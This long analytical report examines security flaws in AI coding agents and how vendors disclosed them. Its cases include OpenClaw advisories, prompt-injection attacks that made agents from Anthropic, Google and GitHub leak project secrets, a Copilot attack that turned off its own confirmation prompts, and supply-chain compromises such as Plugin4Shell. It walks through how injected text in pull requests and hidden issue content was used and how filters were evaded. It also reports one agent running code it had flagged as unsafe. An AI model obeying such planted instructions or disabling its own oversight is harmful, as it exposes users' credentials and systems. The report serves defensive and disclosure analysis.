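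Zhang and colleagues found incomplete denylists especially hard to detect. With the added rules, Semgrep caught 37.5% of them and CodeQL 50%. A denylist's code looks the same whether or not an entry is missing, so only someone who knows what the list should contain can spot the gap. The guard on OpenClaw's settings failed in this way, which is another reason to replace it with an allowlist.

Zhang and colleagues argue that defending the model against malicious prompts is not enough, because attackers can exploit the code around it. Many of the advisories support this, but two of the paper's three examples do not. The paper says the attacks through the folder name and the logs work even if the model refuses every dangerous prompt, although both need a model to read the attacker's text and act on it. The third example, a Telegram web address that OpenClaw wrote into error messages, fits better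 because that kind of leak does not depend on how the model responds.

### What users reported

Advisories cover only the problems that the project accepts as vulnerabilities. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked instead at what users and developers had complained about. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July, used two language models to pick out candidates, and read the candidates themselves. They kept 162 posts about concrete security concerns and 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related on the project's GitHub page.

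They assigned each report CWE codes, often several, and counted 521 instances of 59 types. Most concerned access control, exposed private data, injection or unsafe execution. A code means that the report contained evidence of that weakness, but the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit it.

One Reddit post described an installation in which passwords and API keys sat in ordinary configuration files. Akhond and colleagues used the post to reconstruct a leak with invented secrets. A user asks OpenClaw to find out why a project isn't working. The agent reasonably reads the configuration files, which brings the secrets into its context window. They may then appear in its answer, even though no attacker is involved and the user allowed every step.

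CWE-200, the code for exposed information, describes the outcome but not how the secrets got from a file to the model and then into a reply. Akhond and colleagues therefore added a second set of labels for how a failure develops in an agent. They say conventional categories do not always capture indirect prompt injection, misuse of tools, corrupted memory and abuse of an agent's workflow. CWE does have a code for prompt injection, so the gap is clearer for the other three. If a false instruction enters an agent's long-term memory and causes harm a week later, a code for injection does not record the delay, which an investigator would most need to know.

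Several of the reported problems would not qualify for an advisory. Another post complained of a gateway open to the internet, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging. The project's policy treats public exposure as out of scope and a disabled sandbox as the default. Yet these conditions determine whether a malicious message can harm the user. The researchers also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments, and much of it concerns similar settings, such as giving the agent fewer permissions, isolating it and restricting its network access.

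### Poor security or good disclosure?

Li and colleagues call OpenClaw "a case study in security debt", meaning that its developers put off security work while the project grew. The causes of the flaws are better evidence for this than the number of advisories, because the flaws were in the software whether or not anyone published them. Thirteen advisories about changeable names suggest that the developers had never settled on one way to identify senders across all platforms. The sandbox relied on the default settings of Docker, the program that ran it, and did not reject configurations that removed its protection. To fix this, the developers added 691 lines of code and deleted six.

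The number of advisories depends heavily on who is counting and how much attention a project gets. Li and colleagues report that public trackers had more than 100 advisories and more than ten CVEs by April, while Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories by the middle of that month. OpenClaw got more scrutiny than most products because hundreds of thousands of people had starred it, anyone could read its code, and many researchers wanted to examine it. Claude Code's total of about 29 CVEs therefore does not show that it had a sixteenth as many flaws, especially as some of its fixes received no advisory.

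The advisories also helped users. Each of the three above states what an attacker could do and which release fixed the flaw, and links to the code change. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak gave Copilot customers much less information. On this evidence, OpenClaw had poor security in early 2026 but disclosed its flaws unusually well.

It is harder to tell whether OpenClaw has become safer. New advisories arrived at about 12 a day in late February, 5 a day from March to mid-April and 4 a day over the following month. The developers may have been running out of serious flaws to fix, or researchers may have been losing interest. The project's rules for reports are sensible given its limited staff, but they could also reduce the number of advisories even if the software stayed the same. OpenClaw pays no rewards, and because it receives so many AI-generated scanner findings, it gives low priority to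 reports that don't demonstrate harm. It may also close reports that don't test a current version or explain why they are in scope.

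## Coding agents on GitHub: rewards paid without public advisories

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, who also reported the two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, showed that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak a project's secret keys to a stranger. The stranger only had to write some text on GitHub, the site where developers store and discuss code. All three companies had confirmed the findings and paid rewards, but none had assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

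On a public project, people can usually report a bug by opening an issue or suggest a code change by opening a pull request. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an agent when either arrives. The agent needs secrets, such as an API key for the model and a token that lets it write to the project. It therefore reads strangers' text on a machine that holds those secrets.

### How a comment could expose a project's keys

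Guan first found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University then helped test the same attack on the other agents. Guan named it "Comment and Control", after the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. The attack needs no such server because the agent posts the stolen secrets on GitHub, where the attacker can read them.

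ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's own account, traces the Anthropic flaw to three choices in the code. The tool copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt without cleaning it, put no limits on which tools the model could use, and passed on every secret in its environment. Instructions in a title could make the agent collect those secrets and report them as a security finding, which the tool then posted as a public comment. The secrets also appeared in the automated run's log, which few people read.

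Google's Gemini CLI Action handles issues and routine coding tasks. The researchers added text disguised as trusted content to an issue, and the agent published its own API key in a comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

GitHub's Copilot Agent starts work when someone assigns it an issue. The researchers put their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning it would have seen only a harmless request. The agent saved the secrets in a file and proposed adding that file to the project.

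GitHub's three extra defences against this kind of theft all failed. A filter kept secrets away from the commands the agent ran, but left them readable elsewhere on the same machine. A scanner for leaked secrets missed them because the agent had saved them in a form it did not recognise. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, and the secrets were sent out through GitHub.

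Many projects that used these agents were probably not exposed to every version of the attack, because GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders submit from their own copies of a project. Guan notes that some projects override this default, but does not estimate how many.

### What each company changed

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
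| Where the attacker wrote | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden part of an issue |
| Victim must act | No | No | Yes, by assigning the issue |
| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Change | Blocked one command, revised the documentation | Added instructions to the system prompt | None announced |
| CVE or advisory | No | No | No |

The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give the amount.

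Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also take GitHub tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and it paid the reward in November. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its fix blocked one command used in the demonstration. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but points out that other commands can retrieve the same information and that a code reviewer does not need most of them. This denylist has the same weakness that OpenClaw's developers found in their settings guard.

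Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* documentation now warns people to use the tool only on pull requests they trust. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's run before it starts. This is good advice, especially since a maintainer would probably have noticed this attack in the pull request's title. But limiting a security reviewer to trusted pull requests is awkward, because strangers' code most needs review.

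Google added what Guan calls "guardrail prompts" to the agent's system prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that this doesn't change the underlying threat, because the agent still has the same tools. The added text may well make the attack fail more often, but it only works if the model follows it.

GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with parts of GitHub's code, which showed that the company had tried to prevent this leak. GitHub reopened the report and eventually called the exposure a "known consequence of the current runtime design" that it was looking for ways to restrict. It paid the $500 as thanks for a thoughtful submission.

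Suppose a volunteer added Anthropic's tool to a small project before October 2025 and overrode GitHub's default. If they copied the set-up example in Anthropic's documentation, which fetches the tool's newest code at every run, they would have received the fix automatically. If they pinned a version, they would have kept the old code, and no scanner would have raised an alert. Either way, they had no particular reason to search old comments and logs for leaked keys, or to replace the keys, until Guan's post in April.

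Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that a fourth product, Anthropic's more general Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

### A Copilot flaw that did get a CVE

Microsoft treated an earlier flaw in GitHub Copilot as an ordinary vulnerability. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported it on 29 June 2025 and describes it in the post *GitHub Copilot*. Copilot's agent mode could edit files in a project folder without asking the developer. One of those files contained Copilot's settings, including an experimental option that turned off all requests for confirmation. Malicious text in a source file or web page could make the agent turn on that option and then run any command on the developer's computer.

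Microsoft reproduced the attack and told Rehberger a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported it too. Microsoft released the fix in its monthly updates on 12 August 2025, about six weeks after Rehberger's report, and published CVE-2025-53773 the same day.

The official record, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 as vulnerable from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. With this version range, Tenable could write a check for its vulnerability scanner in the usual way. Tenable's *Security Updates for Microsoft Visual Studio Products (August 2025)* (2025) tells administrators to install 17.14.12. The scanner relies on the version number that the program reports and does not try the attack.

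The record is less helpful about what the flaw was. Microsoft describes it as command injection that lets an attacker "execute code locally", and mentions neither prompt injection nor the settings file. The record does link to Rehberger's post, which explains that the danger comes from asking Copilot to work on text from strangers.

Rehberger also demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a different program from Visual Studio. The record lists no affected version of Visual Studio Code, so it did not show users which release they needed.

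Microsoft was clearer three months later in its description of CVE-2025-62453. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces that description, which names Visual Studio Code and gives the cause as "improper validation of generative ai output". The record also lists CWE-1426, the code for that type of mistake. But Microsoft's January 2026 records for two other Copilot leaks mention neither AI nor prompts.

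CVE-2025-53773 was easier to handle as a CVE than most prompt injection flaws because Microsoft only had to stop a tricked model from turning off its own supervision, not make the model harder to trick. GitHub relies heavily on that supervision. Its researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot with several models and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant, though it could still be "reliably tricked", The Stack reported. Stepankin concluded that developers still needed to watch what the model did, and that better models might eventually allow fewer confirmations.

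Rehberger warned that, besides the settings file, Copilot could edit files that define automatic tasks or connect new tools. Developers who use several agents often keep all their configuration files in the same folder, so one agent could loosen another's restrictions. Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every edit before an agent saves it. This would cover files nobody has thought to protect, but it would also slow the agent down.

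### Reports that vendors did not accept

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for security flaws in eight widely used coding agents by intercepting the messages between each agent and its model and, where they could, studying the agent's code. In every agent, outside text could reach the model as an indirect prompt injection. Five agents in their default settings would run an attacker's commands without asking the user, and four of those would also leak files from anywhere on the computer.

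The researchers list 15 issues they reported to the vendors. Two received CVEs. The paper's table marks three more as duplicates of earlier reports, though its text counts two. The remaining ten are listed only as "reported", and some of those vendors may have acted since.

Both CVEs were for mistakes in how an agent interpreted a command before deciding whether to run it. These are conventional bugs that a developer can find in the code and correct. The ten without an outcome include similar bugs, but also design decisions, such as letting one agent read and write files outside the project folder without the user's approval.

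The list leaves out an unstated number of issues that vendors considered intended behaviour and would not fix. Lee and colleagues say the main reason was that the user starts the task that triggers the attack, which put the reports outside the vendors' security criteria. The researchers reply that developers do these tasks all day, such as searching the web or downloading a project.

Microsoft's own score for CVE-2025-53773 weakens the vendors' reason, because it records that the attack needed some action by the victim. Flaws that require the victim to open a file or click a link have received CVEs for decades. An attack is less severe if it needs the user to act, but the flaw is normally still a vulnerability.

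Vendors can also disagree about nearly identical flaws. Tenable reported in 2025 that an attacker could influence Copilot Chat through a file name in a project. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust a folder, already protected them. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says that no fix will follow. OpenClaw's developers received a similar report about folder names, rated it high severity and published an advisory. A lower severity would have been reasonable for Tenable's attack, which required the victim to approve some actions by mistake, but Copilot Chat users have only Tenable's notice to learn from.

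Willison's review of Rehberger's August 2025 reports shows the same unevenness across more products. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings much as Copilot could, and its developer fixed the problem. Cursor's leak through diagrams and Claude Code's leak through commands classed as safe both received CVEs. But in what Willison calls an alarming number of cases, the vendor had not fixed the flaw 90 or 120 days after the report, and Rehberger published it so that users could judge the risk.

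Willison thinks most of the unfixed flaws could not be repaired without making the product much less useful. Devin, an agent that works on programming tasks by itself, is a plausible example. Rehberger spent $500 testing it and found that it had no protection against injected commands and several ways to send data out, including a browser and a shell. Removing those tools would stop the leaks, but Devin needs them to write and test software. This explains why a vendor might not repair such a flaw quickly, though it is a poor reason to leave customers uninformed, because they can still decide which projects and passwords to give the agent.

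### What two penetration tests found inside closed products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how its IBM Research team attacked two unnamed proprietary agent systems in 2025 to find weaknesses before criminals did. The team could see the systems' code and hear the developers defend their decisions, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial agents.

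The first was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub. When a developer tagged an issue, the assistant looked for the cause and could propose a fix. If the issue described an error that did not match the project's code, the assistant often treated the description as true. An outsider who could only post issues could therefore invent an error and steer the assistant towards a harmful change.

When an attack failed, the assistant also explained in detail what it had done. Attackers could practise on their own project until the attack worked, then use it on someone else's.

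The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of these had lesser-known features that could run other commands. The testers used these features to take control of the machine, which was poorly isolated. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects, so one malicious issue could have put those customers at risk even if they had never seen it.

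When the testers asked what protection the assistant had, its developers said that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because an attacker can hide text in the issue that the agent can read but the person applying the tag can't see. A developer who asks for a bug fix has agreed to let the assistant read the issue and propose new code, but probably not to let a stranger take over the machine.

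The second system let customers build their own chatbots. Customers could run code on the company's servers, either by asking the model or through a tool builder that did not involve the model. The tool builder route is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability. In one test of the model, it identified the requested code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The servers did not restrict outgoing connections, and data from one session could remain available in another.

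One development team had assumed its existing cloud security was sufficient because it had protected other software. The monitoring systems did not flag the attacks, which came from trusted internal services, and did not always log what the agent had been told or why it acted. If a real attacker had used these flaws, the developers might have had trouble finding out.

The testers reported the weaknesses to the people responsible for each product and helped fix them. Two tests are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, but they are evidence against the idea that stricter internal reviews keep them out of commercial agents. The paper gives no product names or identifiers, so customers cannot tell from it whether they use the affected software.

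### What a reward tells users

A company can pay a researcher for useful work without accepting that its product has a vulnerability, although the headline in The Next Web implies that the three companies accepted this by paying for the reports. Anthropic did rate the flaw critical, but GitHub paid while maintaining that it had already known of the limitation. Paying a researcher also does not commit a company to telling anyone else.

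The reward amounts are not a good measure of how dangerous the flaws were either. Anthropic paid the least of the three for a flaw it scored at 9.4, and GitHub paid five times as much for one it had at first said posed no significant risk.

Reward programmes are also under strain because researchers now use AI to find bugs faster. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest reward year, compared with about $17 million to 344 the year before. Apple limited how many bugs one researcher can report, and Google changed how much it pays for them. Companies with a growing pile of reports have a reason to define narrowly what they will pay for, since this saves them time. If they use the same definition to decide what to disclose, they won't tell customers about the bugs it excludes.

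### The argument over CVEs for prompt injection

Opponents of assigning CVEs to prompt injection point out that every agent is susceptible to it. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every tested coding agent was vulnerable, and attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. A CVE is supposed to identify one flaw in one product. If every agent received one for sometimes obeying malicious text, the identifiers would not help anyone choose between products or decide when to update. There would also be no fixed version to install, because better training and stronger instructions only make the attack less likely to work.

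Guan partly agrees, writing that prompt injection in these agents "is not a bug", because reading issues and pull requests is their job. Guan compares it to phishing, in which a criminal deceives an employee who has to read outside email. Nobody assigns a CVE to an employee's gullibility, but a company can be at fault for giving every employee the password to its production systems. Guan sees the agents' access to powerful tools and secrets as the comparable mistake.

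Supporters of CVEs focus on what the product allowed after the model was fooled. The Next Web points out that a GitHub token stolen through prompt injection can do the same damage as one stolen through a conventional bug. Another Anthropic product, a connector for the Git version-control system, has had CVEs of this kind for three flaws that let attackers insert backdoors through the projects it processed.

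The CVE Program's current rules took effect four months after Guan's disclosure. They mostly support the second side, because they do not require a vulnerability to come from a single faulty line of code or to have a complete fix. The main obstacle is that the rules usually exclude ways of bypassing an imperfect detection technique, but this exclusion covers only part of what happened in the three cases.

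GitHub has the weakest case for leaving its flaw without a CVE. A disguised secret that gets past its secret scanner would not normally qualify, because the scanner is a detection technique. But GitHub also built a filter specifically to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, and that filter had a gap. The gap is still a weakness even though the agent also failed to recognise a malicious issue. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's machines, but that need not prevent a CVE, as Microsoft's CVE entries for hosted services show.

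Anthropic revised its warning after Guan's report. People who had installed the tool before then could reasonably have expected a security product to handle hostile pull requests, although Anthropic can argue that it never promised the tool would withstand prompt injection, so the attack crossed no boundary. A CVE record could also have named the flaw's causes in the code, such as the unrestricted tools. Blocking one command would not have justified calling the next version fixed, but the record could have said that the risk remained.

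Google's case is the hardest to fit into a CVE because the fix only adds text for the model and leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. A record might have to list every version as affected, and a scanner would then raise an alert that no update could clear. After a while, administrators tend to ignore such alerts, along with others they should read.

An advisory without a CVE would avoid that problem. Even without agreement on whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, Google could have told users that outsiders' comments might expose the API key and that the new instructions reduced the risk but didn't remove it. It could also have advised users to limit the agent's tools and replace any key that might have leaked.

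## Updates and add-ons that carry the attack

Sometimes the newest version of a piece of software contains the attack. Agents receive updates to their own software and to the add-ons that give them tools and instructions, often without anyone approving each update. Anyone who can publish an update, legitimately or with stolen credentials, can reach everyone who installs it. Installing the newest version is still normally the right response to a security flaw, because old versions keep their known flaws.

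### Amazon Q: a malicious prompt in an official release

In July 2025 an outsider planted a malicious prompt in version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as an extension in the editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt contained commands meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

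The prompt reached customers through Amazon's own release process. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had too much access. The outsider used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. None of Amazon's checks had stopped the compromised release, but Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running.

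Amazon published its notice on 23 July and revised it two days later. thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) preserves the original, in which Amazon wrote that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that the issue had not affected end users. In the revised notice, Amazon acknowledges that it distributed the malicious code and asks customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including copies adapted by other developers. Amazon reported no harm in either notice, but customers who read only the first might not have realised that the code could be on their computers.

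The revised notice is much more useful than Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak. It gives the cause, the affected and fixed versions, an identifier (CVE-2025-8217) and a hash of the bad release. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so an administrator can use it to find the file even if someone has renamed it. The CVE record, which GCVE reproduces, links to Amazon's notice, a GitHub advisory and the repaired release. But Amazon titled the record "Inert Malicious script", so a search of CVE titles for prompt injection would miss it.

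Amazon lists version 1.84.0 as the only affected release, so customers who followed the usual advice to update promptly were more exposed to this attack than those who had not updated for a month.

### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean releases, then a leak

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. According to *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), the package had 15 clean releases before one added code that stole email by copying users' messages to the package's author.

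Anyone who tested an earlier version would have found that it worked properly, and the author's record gave no reason for suspicion. This is a weakness of reviewing an add-on only once, before its first installation.

Suppose Maria's assistant uses postmark-mcp and asks her to confirm every email to a new address. She asks it to send an invoice to a client. The assistant shows her the client's address, she approves, and the tool sends the invoice to the client and a copy to the package's author. The model has followed her instructions. A confirmation request could have stopped the payroll leak described at the start, but not this one, because the tool adds the extra recipient only after she approves the message.

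Moving the permission check to another computer would not solve this either. Kodathala proposes a separate gateway that checks each tool call against rules the agent cannot change, including rules about who may receive email. In tests on 15 models, the gateway blocked every attack that the models failed to refuse. But the gateway checks only the request to the tool, so a dishonest tool can still do something else after the gateway approves it.

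### Cline: an update that installed another agent

In February 2026 someone published a compromised release of the command-line version of Cline, a coding agent. Installing it also silently installed a second agent, OpenClaw. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in eight hours.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so software that looks for known malware would have been unlikely to flag it. But the people affected had an agent on their computers that they had not chosen, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. They would also have had no reason to follow OpenClaw's advisories.

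Other compromised releases have spread faster. Kodathala cites LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, whose malicious builds were downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. There may be fewer victims than downloads, because one build server may download a package many times a day. Still, a security team that reads changelogs once a week, or waits for a CVE, would learn about such a release long after its automatic systems had installed it.

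A malicious release of the agent itself is also harder to contain than a malicious web page, because it can change the harness, including its permission prompts and deny rules, while the page can only mislead the model. Kodathala writes that a permission system inside a compromised process "is compromised along with it". Limits enforced outside that process, such as a company firewall or a separate account with few privileges, would still apply.

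### Plugin4Shell: when a pinned plugin could change

One defence against a bad update is to pin each add-on to a version that someone has reviewed. Many plugins are stored in Git repositories, where each snapshot of the code, called a commit, is identified by a 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can list the reviewed commit's hash, so later changes to the repository should not reach users.

In May 2026 the security company AIR found that four coding agents did not enforce these pins properly. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published on 17 September, names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names to deliver different code, and the agent would accept it as the pinned version.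 *Plugin4Shell* describes a one-line fix that makes the agent check which commit it has and stop if it is not the pinned one.

The replacement code would run with the user's permissions, so it could read the user's files and reach the same internal systems as the user. The attack does not involve the model, which makes Plugin4Shell an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability. AIR calls it "zero-click" because someone who already had a plugin from a marketplace they trusted could receive the malicious code without doing anything.

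The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists several ways to get it: the plugin's author could turn malicious, someone else could take over the author's account, or the repository could pass to a new owner. AIR reports from earlier research that 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents were vulnerable to takeover through their repositories or had already been taken over that way. AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, so it benefits from alarming figures, but it is plausible that people abandon repositories that others still depend on.

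AIR's headline claim that the flaw affected "millions of agents" is less certain. The main version of the attack relies on misleading names, and AIR itself says a marketplace could block it by accepting plugins only from hosts that reject such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins hosted on GitHub therefore seem to have been safe from that version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that this restriction would not prevent. For the other three agents, exposure depended on how many people used plugins hosted outside GitHub.

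### Four vendors, one mistake and one line in a changelog

AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June 2026. The table shows how each responded.

| Agent | Repair | What the vendor's public notes contained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, 16 June | Nine changes, none about checking pinned plugins |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
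| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September | No entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch the retired product |

Anthropic acted fastest, but only AIR's account, which includes Anthropic's confirmation to AIR on 17 June, links the fix to version 2.1.179. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179*, cover matters such as lost connections and mouse-wheel scrolling. The line most closely related to the flaw is about plugins loading faster in remote sessions. For three months, a team deciding whether to install the update had no sign that it restored a security guarantee.

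Anthropic had a better reason to say nothing at first than it did with the Claude Code sandbox, because the other three agents had the same flaw and a clear description in June could have shown attackers how to target those agents' users. That reason largely disappeared when AIR published its findings in September, but in November the June entry in Anthropic's changelog still did not mention the repair.

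OpenAI's line accurately describes what changed, and a programmer could work out that Codex had not checked pins before. But it does not identify the change as a security fix or explain that someone could have replaced a plugin. Users who installed plugins before the fix would need that information to decide whether to reinstall them or look for signs of tampering.

In about July 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot users could pin plugins to an exact commit, according to release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository, according to Digital Matters, but AIR had already reported in June that this guarantee could fail.

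In early December it was still unclear whether GitHub had fixed the flaw. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists new versions of Copilot's command-line tool as late as 27 November, and one of them may have fixed it. No announcement of a fix seems to have followed AIR's report, so a Copilot user would have to study the code or test a plugin to find out.

Google had moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to a newer product, Antigravity CLI, in June. Retiring a product can be a reasonable alternative to repairing it if its remaining users know they need to switch. Someone who kept Gemini CLI because it worked could easily have missed Google's answer, which became public through AIR.

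As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory on Plugin4Shell and the flaw had no CVE, according to a report by The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. The flaw would fit a CVE as easily as the curl bug did, because the faulty code is in a known place, each version either checks the commit or does not, and adding the check fixes the flaw. Each vendor also wrote its own code and could fix it, so the CVE Program's rules suggest a separate identifier for each agent. With those identifiers, a scanner could have warned users of affected versions of Claude Code or Codex, and shown that Gemini CLI had no safe version.

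Companies have some ways to protect themselves. Since June 2026, Anthropic has let administrators set a minimum version of Claude Code, and older versions won't start. A company that knew of AIR's findings could set the minimum to 2.1.179 to get working plugin pins. Digital Matters also recommends controlling who can add new plugin sources and tracking which repositories the pins point to. Both measures would help with all four agents.

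### Why skills are hard to check

Pinning ensures only that users get the version someone reviewed. The reviewer still has to recognise a malicious add-on, which can be harder with a skill than with an ordinary program. A skill may include scripts, but it often consists mainly of instructions in plain language.

Most security scanners look for patterns in code and are not built to judge instructions in English. Suppose a skill for preparing monthly accounts tells the agent to collect the firm's invoices and upload them to an address. The same instruction is fine if the address belongs to Maria's accountant but steals her data if it belongs to a stranger. To tell the difference, a reviewer has to know who owns the address and what Maria expected the skill to do.

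A reviewer could ask a language model to judge the skill's instructions, which may catch many crude attacks. But the model has to read those instructions, and they could mislead it too. An author can also keep the skill itself harmless but have it fetch further instructions from a web page, then change the page after the review.

Agents cannot be relied on to stop malicious skills once they have them. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code, another coding agent. These figures do not measure how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, and agents with other models or stricter permissions could do much better.

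The usual way of installing add-ons makes careful review less likely. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill in a Claude Code plugin can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an outside tool. The user agrees to install the plugin but does not approve each part. The parts all run with the user's full permissions and without a sandbox. Marketplaces can pin plugins, so Red Hat's description of plugin updates as having no version pins or content hashes is too broad, but it fits plugins that users install straight from a repository's latest code. One malicious commit to such a repository would reach everyone who installed the plugin afterwards.

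Since May 2026, Claude Code's plugin browser has shown each plugin's commands, skills, tool connections and last update date before installation. This could help a user notice an unexpected tool connection in a simple formatting plugin, but it would not reveal a malicious sentence inside an expected skill.

Add-ons are also becoming easier to move between agents. Vaughan reports that on 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, published a shared plugin format called Agent Plugins 1.0. Developers will be able to package a skill once for all the agents that support the format. This will also help attackers who write malicious skills, although a shared format may make it easier to build one scanner for several marketplaces.

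### How often skills leak credentials

A skill can leak private information even if its author meant no harm. Suppose the accounts skill contains a script that connects to Maria's bank. While testing it, the author made the script print the access key to check that it had loaded correctly, and forgot to remove that line. The key enters the context window with the rest of the script's output, and may appear in a reply or a log. A reviewer who looks only at the script might consider the line untidy but harmless, because in an ordinary program only the person running it would see the output.

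*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, by Ying Zhang of Wake Forest University and colleagues, examines leaks of credentials such as passwords and access keys. The researchers randomly selected 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace with more than 1.6 million. According to the university's summary, *AI agents are all the rage*, they found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills and sorted them into ten patterns. Some skills contained instructions to steal credentials, while others leaked them because the developer had written insecure code.

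About 3% of the sampled skills were affected, with an average of more than three issues each. If the same share applied to all 1.6 million skills, about 49,000 would be affected. That estimate is rough because the marketplace may have changed since the researchers took their sample. It also doesn't show how many people are at risk, since some skills may have thousands of users and others none.

Attackers could have exploited 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. After the researchers reported the problems, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills, and most of the flaws caused by careless coding were repaired.

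Those repairs protect people who install the skills later, but some existing users still have to delete their own copies, because removing a skill from a marketplace may not delete it from their computers. Anyone whose access key was exposed also has to replace it. If a marketplace removes a listing without notifying its users, they are less informed than Amazon's customers were after the Amazon Q release.

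In February 2026 the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub (OpenClaw's marketplace) and a second site. It found at least one critical security issue in 534 (13%) and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. This is compatible with the lower Wake Forest figure because Snyk looked for many kinds of problem and drew on different marketplaces. OpenClaw's advisories exclude malicious skills, so users cannot rely on the advisories to find out which skills are dangerous.

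### What a changelog is worth when the attacker may write it

A changelog contains only what a release's publisher chooses to write. This is tolerable when an honest publisher leaves things out. But postmark-mcp's developer had no reason to announce that the package would start copying email, and an attacker who publishes a release under someone else's name can describe it as a few bug fixes. A false note about an urgent security fix may even persuade careful users to install the release sooner.

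Digital signatures address part of this problem. A developer signs a release with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature before installing the release. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved those exact files. A signature from the author would not have exposed the postmark-mcp release. Signing would not have helped with Amazon Q either, because the malicious code was already in the official repository when Amazon built the release.

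Signatures are more useful against someone who has stolen only the ability to publish, as in the Cline case. Users' software could have rejected that release if it had required a valid signature and Cline's developers had kept the signing key separate from their publishing credentials. A signed build record can offer similar protection by showing whether a package came from the project's public code and its normal build system, but neither method can show that the code is safe.

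Pinning an earlier, clean version would have protected users of Amazon Q, postmark-mcp and Cline. As Plugin4Shell showed, pinning works only if the installer checks that the files it received match the pin. Users cannot tell from a hash in a configuration file whether the installer makes this check.

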